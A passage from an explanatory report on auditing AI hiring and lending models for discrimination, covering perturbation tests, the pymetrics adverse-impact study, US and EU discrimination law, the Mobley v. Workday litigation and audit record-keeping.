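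This makes the question precise but excludes any disadvantage that arose earlier. Greiner and Rubin admit, in a passage that Kohler-Hausmann quotes, that much depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". Exonerating the decider is reasonable if the question is whether one employer treated applicants fairly, but less so if the employer chose criteria that it knew would pass on earlier discrimination.

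Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that perceiving race often includes perceiving other things. Suppose a prosecutor sees a defendant as Black and therefore assumes he is poor. A researcher who makes the defendants' apparent incomes equal then removes part of the effect of perceived race. That choice may be justified, but the justification depends on a view about what fair treatment requires. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann complain that researchers seldom state or defend that view, but they don't claim that testing for discrimination is impossible.

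Perception is also awkward to apply to a language model. OLMo, one of the models in the advice tests described earlier, never predicted "Black" from requests in African American Vernacular English but still recommended lower salaries in response to them. A test defined by perceived race would exclude that result, even though people who write in the dialect would get worse advice.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, offer an account that fits models better. They treat race as a collection of elements, such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which a researcher can change. They propose either exposing decision-makers to a racial cue or comparing members of the same group who differ in one element, such as skin tone. Either design can support a claim about the element under test without a theory of how to change a person's race.

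It is difficult to infer the effect of race as a whole from the effect of one element. Kohler-Hausmann objects that each element's effect depends partly on the others, so changing one may alter what the rest do. A tester can check this in a model. Suppose a new name lowers a score by 2 points, a change of dialect lowers it by 2, and the two together lower it by 9. The separate effects add up to 4 points, less than half the penalty for an applicant with both. Wasow and Sen's slides describe the approach as a partial solution, which seems right.

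Weinberger thinks Sen and Wasow can't explain why researchers pick the names they do. He regards a name as a signal of race, not a part of it, and thinks a good test changes the signal to what it would plausibly have been if the person had belonged to the other group. He argues that this is compatible with race being a social construct. An auction house could similarly test how authenticity affects a painting's price by relabelling a genuine work as a forgery, even though the value people place on authenticity is a social convention.

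A perturbation test works less well when there are too many signals to change. After the first presidential debate of 2016, some academics staged a version in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, with the same words and gestures. Many in the audience reacted more negatively to the male "Clinton" than they had to the original, and wondered why he smiled so much. This doesn't establish that Clinton's sex hadn't counted against her, because people judge a smile differently in a man and a woman. The director could have told the actor to smile less, but then his other gestures might have needed adjusting too, with no clear point at which to stop.

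On this account, changing the names on CVs can give fairly solid support for a claim of bias, but changing a person's apparent sex in a video interview does not. Weinberger concedes that his method can't separate race from class, because a researcher has to draw that line before choosing the signals. A claim of bias also needs an argument that the two versions deserved the same result. That argument is easy to make for two CVs with the same skills and different names, but much harder if the applicants' neighbourhoods also differ.

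### Why the absence of a shift does not clear a model

If a test finds no shift and has enough data to rule out a large one, it supports the claim that changing this feature makes little difference on average in these cases. A model can pass such a test and still put a group at a disadvantage.

Many weak proxies can add up to a large gap between groups even when each one passes the test. Suppose a model adds one point for each of 30 features, such as a hobby, a turn of phrase or a former employer, and 60% of White applicants but 40% of Black applicants have each feature. Changing any one feature moves the score by one point, so each would pass a test with a margin of 2 points. But White applicants would average 18 points and Black applicants 12.

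Some effects also appear only when features are changed together. Suppose a model deducts 10 points if either the name or the college suggests that an applicant is Black. Jamal Jones, a graduate of Howard University, loses 10 points. If the tester changes only his name, to Greg Baker, he still loses 10 points because of the college, so the shift is zero. Changing only the college also produces no shift. Weinberger makes a similar point about the résumé experiments, which would fail if employers could still infer race from the applicant's neighbourhood or college after the name had changed.

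The test can also miss bias in the training examples. To build a model for a client, pymetrics uses the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role as examples of success, and random profiles from its database as examples of failure. If the client had hired unfairly in the past, the model might learn to favour people who play the games like its current staff. The model could do this without any data on race, so changing the race on an application wouldn't change its predictions.

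A null result for Black and White names doesn't show whether a model is biased against Asian applicants, older applicants or people with disabilities. Because the result is an average, it can also miss a penalty on a small subgroup, such as Black women over 50. A developer can also build a model to pass a known test without making its decisions any fairer.

### What outcome data add

Bommasani and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, obtained pymetrics's records of more than 4 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The models scored applicants on how they played, without using names or stated demographics, so changing an applicant's race on file would not have changed their score.

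The researchers instead compared how often the models recommended applicants from each group. They counted a difference as *adverse impact* when it was statistically significant and a group's rate was below 80% of the highest group's rate. No group came close to the 80% threshold when they pooled all positions, but the result was different when they analysed each position separately and corrected for the number of positions.

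| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to White rate | Positions analysed | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |

About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact against their group. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most successful group for each position, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Adverse impact affected Black applicants in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions but 3.1% of sales positions.

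Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers, shows how pooling can hide gaps. Its example is a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, two patterns that cancel out when pooled. Opposite gaps like these are probably not the main explanation for the pymetrics result, because the models had adverse impact on White applicants in only 0.5% of positions. More likely, pooling diluted large gaps in some positions with small gaps in the rest. In either case, an auditor should check each position separately, because applicants apply for a particular job and not for the average of 1,746.

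pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before using it. The gaps among real applicants are therefore a warning against relying only on checks made during development, when the people in the test data may differ from those who later apply.

Outcome data also show what happens to one person across several employers. pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days, and some employers share the same model. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation from any of them, more than expected if the decisions were independent. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52, but some people could still be repeatedly rejected for the jobs they actually chose. A perturbation test of a single model would miss this pattern because it measures one decision at a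 time.

However, the recommendation rates don't show why the gaps arose. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, or of whether the games predicted performance. They also didn't know whom the employers hired. The study doesn't support Stanford HAI's claim that these tools increase racial bias, because it didn't compare the models' recommendations with the decisions the same employers would have made without them.

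Only about 38% of applicants reported belonging to one of the four groups in the table. The researchers had to leave out positions with too few reports, so they expect that they undercounted adverse impact. This is plausible for the number of people affected, but the percentage of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who don't.

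Outcome data and perturbation tests can fill some of each other's gaps. The adverse impact on Black applicants was concentrated in about 82 positions, so a tester could start with the models for those positions. The tester could change the game features one at a time and in groups to find which ones lower Black applicants' scores, then check whether those features predict good work in the job.

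## What courts and regulators accept as evidence

Discrimination law in the United States and the European Union recognises two main claims. *Disparate treatment*, which European law calls *direct discrimination*, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, as when an employer refuses to hire women. *Disparate impact*, or *indirect discrimination*, means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Duke Power's diploma rule is the classic case.

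As Weerts and colleagues explain, disparate treatment in the US requires either intent or explicit use of the protected attribute. Direct discrimination, the EU counterpart, doesn't require intent, and the defendant can almost never justify it. The table shows how perturbation test results bear on each claim.

| Test result | Disparate treatment / direct discrimination | Disparate impact / indirect discrimination |
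|---|---|---|
| Changing the stated race or sex flips decisions | Strong evidence that the attribute affected the outcome | Useful only if outcomes also differ between groups |
| Changing a proxy flips decisions | US: needs evidence of intent as well. EU: needs a very close link between proxy and attribute | Helps to identify the rule behind a gap between groups |
| No shift | Weakens the claim about the feature tested | Leaves the claim open |

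### But-for causation

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender discriminates because of sex under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination. The Court asked whether sex was a *but-for cause*, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it. It described the test as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, the man's sex is a but-for cause of his firing. An outcome can have several such causes, so the employer can't escape liability by pointing to another one.

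This closely resembles the logic of a perturbation test. In the first hiring example, changing the name from Greg Baker to Jamal Jones cost the applicant an interview. If the name stands for race, race was a but-for cause of the rejection. The second applicant's score also fell, but the employer would have rejected him under either name. He could still argue under Title VII that race was a "motivating factor", but an employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway doesn't have to pay damages. Federal age discrimination law doesn't allow motivating-factor claims, so an older applicant has to show but-for causation.

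Random variation makes individual claims harder to prove. If a new name lowers an applicant's chance of approval from 50% to 40%, nobody can say whether this applicant would have been approved under the old name. The test is better evidence of a pattern across many applicants. It also doesn't settle whether anyone intended to discriminate. It is still unclear how American courts should apply the intent requirement to a model that learned its behavior from data.

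### Testers and invented applicants

American courts have long accepted evidence from testers. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a property company told a Black tester that it had no apartments available, but told a White tester that it did. The Supreme Court let the Black tester sue even though she never meant to rent, because the Fair Housing Act gives any person a right to truthful information about available housing. The White tester, who had been told the truth, couldn't sue on that ground. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether testers who don't want a job can sue under Title VII.

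Because an invented applicant can't sue, an audit that uses invented CVs will usually reach a court through an expert witness supporting a real applicant's claim. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls the expert has to show that the method is reliable and that the expert applied it reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider, among other things, a method's known error rate. A tester who has measured the noise floor and run a positive control can give much better evidence of the error rate than one who ran each CV once.

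### Why proxies fit neither claim neatly

The lender in the earlier examples deducts 12 points from people in listed districts and never looks at race. In the US, the deduction would be disparate treatment if the lender had chosen the districts because of who lived there. A perturbation test can't show why the lender chose them, though emails about drawing up the list might. Without such evidence, the applicant has to claim disparate impact and prove that the deduction harms Black applicants as a group. The lender then gets a chance to justify the deduction.

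In EU law, using a proxy can itself be direct discrimination if the proxy is "inextricably linked" to the protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues cite *Dekker* (1990), where the EU's Court of Justice treated a decision based on pregnancy as one based on sex. They take guidance from the reasoning of British courts, which require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the rule disadvantages must belong to the protected group. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. This was direct discrimination because the rule disadvantaged only men, even though it affected only those aged 60 to 64.

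The Court of Justice has been less strict. In *WABE* (2021), it said that a ban on large, conspicuous religious or political signs at work could be direct discrimination because some religions require such signs, even though some people wear them for political reasons. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), it decided that a person's country of birth was not closely enough linked to ethnic origin for direct discrimination.

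In the original loan example, all the applicants in listed districts are Black, so the deduction would meet the British test. It would fail if a single White applicant lived in one. This seems a fragile basis for a decision, and Weerts and colleagues note that requiring exact correspondence works better for links created by law, such as pension ages, than for links that arise from social conditions. They suggest that courts really look for a deterministic link, by asking whether the criterion would have applied to this person but for the protected attribute. Answering that for an address requires the kind of causal assumptions discussed earlier.

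The claimant must also show that the proxy had a significant influence on the outcome, though it needn't be the main cause. A perturbation test is most useful here, because it gives direct evidence of influence if changing the proxy alone turns a rejection into an acceptance. Even with that evidence, courts distinguish the reason for a decision from a background fact. For example, a woman dismissed for stealing from the changing room of a women-only gym wouldn't have been there but for her sex, yet the reason for her dismissal was the theft.

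### Disparate impact in the US in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely turned against disparate-impact claims, but several laws still allow them. An April 2025 executive order, quoted in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the main enforcer in employment. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC told its offices to close all investigations of disparate-impact charges by the end of September 2025. People whose charges rested only on disparate impact received a letter allowing them to sue on their own. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. According to the opinion, an employer only has to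 show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose.

That opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, as Scott (2026), a Democratic congressman, reminded the EEOC's chair. The statute requires employers to show that a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, which sounds stricter than the Justice Department's version. The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the 80% rule for selection rates. But private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce Title VII's disparate impact rules, according to the National Law Review.

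Credit law has changed more. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under Title VII, the age discrimination law and the Fair Housing Act, but has never ruled on whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them. In April 2026 the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, issued a rule, effective July 21, stating that the Act doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims. The CFPB had based its earlier regulation on congressional reports from the 1970s, but it now gives more weight to the Act's text, which doesn't mention effects. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and others challenged the rule in court in May.

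Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that a lender that adopts a neutral criterion as a proxy still commits intentional discrimination under the rule, and that the rule does not change the Fair Housing Act or state laws. A proxy shift in a mortgage model could therefore still support a federal disparate-impact claim. For a car loan, under the CFPB's reading, the applicant would need either evidence that the lender chose the criterion as a proxy for race or a state law that allows a disparate-impact claim.

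The Justice Department also says plaintiffs must prove that a specific practice caused the gap and offer an equally effective alternative that narrows it. A tester can help with both by rerunning every application without the suspect feature. Suppose the lender approves 600 of 1,000 White applicants and 400 of 1,000 Black applicants. Without the district deduction, it would approve 620 and 560. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 6, so the deduction accounts for 14 points. If the model predicts repayment equally well without the deduction, that version is a candidate for the alternative. The usual test, which changes one applicant's district at a time, would show neither result unless the tester also counted how many people in each group the deduction affects.

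### What *Mobley v. Workday* has decided

The best-known American case about hiring software has produced several rulings, but none on whether the software discriminates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers using its products rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The table draws on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

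| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed disparate-impact claims |
| May 2025 | Provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim |
| May 2026 | Let Workday withhold its bias-testing data |
| June 2026 | Allowed claims under California law |
| July 2026 | Refused an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age law |

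In 2024, the judge relied partly on the number of rejections and on emails that arrived outside business hours, including one that came within an hour of an application. Those allegations were enough to let the case continue, which requires much less than proving discrimination.

The plaintiffs asked for a class action in September 2026. They argue that Morehouse College, a historically Black college on Mobley's résumé, could have revealed his race, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). A tester could check this by replacing Morehouse with a similar college, but shouldn't assume which way the score will move, because language models favoured candidates from Morehouse in experiments by Karvonen and Marks.

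Workday opposed the class action in November and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and couldn't analyse age because the data didn't include it, and that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The court has yet to rule on these arguments, and the hearing is on March 9, 2027.

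A perturbation test could fill part of this gap. The tester doesn't need anyone's real age, because they can write pairs of CVs that differ only in graduation year and other dates. The test could show whether a feature responds to signs of age, but not whether Workday's software scored a particular applicant or whether the employer acted on the score. The plaintiffs would need system logs and employers' records to show that. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features and that each customer configures them, so a test of one feature at one employer would be weak evidence about other features or employers.

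### Proof in Europe

Under the EU's equality directives, a claimant in a civil case has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The defendant then has to prove that there was none, which gives European claimants an advantage over American ones. A consistent shift in a model's predictions after a change of name could support that presumption. The defendant could answer with evidence that the test used the wrong version of the model or that the edit changed the applicant's qualifications.

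Secrecy can also count against the defendant. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the employer has to prove that the system doesn't discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant has no right to see the employer's file on the successful candidate, but that a refusal to disclose anything may help to establish a presumption of discrimination. Neither case involved a model, but both would help an applicant who can show a gap between groups and can't see how the software works.

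The directives don't require courts to accept situation testing, so its status depends on national law. France's criminal code has accepted it since 2006, even when the tester applied only to expose discrimination. The provision refers to people who made a request, so it fits real testers better than invented CVs. Nearest-neighbour comparisons of past decisions are also called situation testing, but they are statistical evidence and don't fall under that provision.

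### What audit rules ask for

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent audit each year. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, racial group and combination of the two, and divides it by the highest group's rate. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't set a pass mark, cover age, or require the auditor to test whether changing an input changes the tool's output.

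Of the two invented hiring models compared earlier, the one that selects purely on experience has a ratio of 0.67, while the one that deducts 5 points from every woman's test score has a ratio of 1.00. An employer using the second model could publish its ratio and comply with the law while penalising every female applicant. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the maximum penalty for breaking the law at $1,500 per violation per day, though a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement.

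Other rules leave more room for perturbation tests, but few mention them:

| Rule | What it asks for | Changed inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly comparison of selection or scoring rates | Not required |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 (as passed in 2024) | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, with impact assessments | Not required |
| California, employment regulations (2025) | No set test, but courts may consider whether and how well an employer tested for bias | Not required, but useful evidence |
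| New York State, insurance circular letter (2024) | Checks for proxies, and for variables that drive gaps between groups | Suggested, as "sensitivity analysis" |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Examination of data for bias, steps to reduce it, and automatic logs | Not required |

The New York insurance letter comes closest to naming the method, but it applies to insurers' underwriting and pricing, not to hiring or loans. California's regulations define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. They also make the quality, scope and recency of an employer's testing relevant to a claim or defence, so a test with 20 résumés and 50 names could be challenged on its quality and scope.

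The EU AI Act requires providers of systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit to examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. They may use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this under strict conditions. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest. Colorado postponed its own AI law from February to June 2026. These dates may have changed since.

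### Records that make a test usable

An opposing expert should be able to repeat the test, or at least recalculate the result. The table shows what a tester might record for the earlier loan example, which compared a name change with a paraphrase.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| System | Screening model version 4.2, with the lender's own settings and approval threshold |
| Dates | All runs from November 3 to 5, 2026 |
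| Prompts | Full instructions, temperature and random seeds |
| Pairs | 1,000 base inputs, each with a new name and a paraphrase; 14 other pairs rejected, with reasons |
| Planned comparisons | Net shift for the name, and its difference from the paraphrase; fixed on October 28 |
| Raw outputs | Every answer with its time, including errors and repeat runs |

The version and dates matter because a shift measured in November 2026 doesn't prove how an earlier model treated someone who applied in 2024. The dated plan protects the tester from accusations of running many comparisons and reporting only the worst. Raw outputs let the other side check the flips. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the files, helps show that they are the originals. The tester should also keep evidence that the lender used these settings, such as a configuration file or a signed statement.

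California requires employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. At the federal level, the EEOC has proposed dropping the record-keeping requirements in the Uniform Guidelines, according to Seyfarth, so an employer may not have kept the old scores a tester needs.

Whether outsiders can see a bias test can depend on who ordered it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe the May 2026 ruling in *Mobley*, which let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company hadn't given the data to a regulator. Mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet didn't change this. The three, who write for a law firm, advise companies to run such tests under their lawyers' direction. That may be sound advice for a defendant, but it lets a company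 advertise its testing without showing applicants the results.

The same ruling let Workday withhold its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. An applicant's expert may therefore have to get the model from the vendor and the settings, thresholds and past applications from each employer. The expert should record the source of each item.
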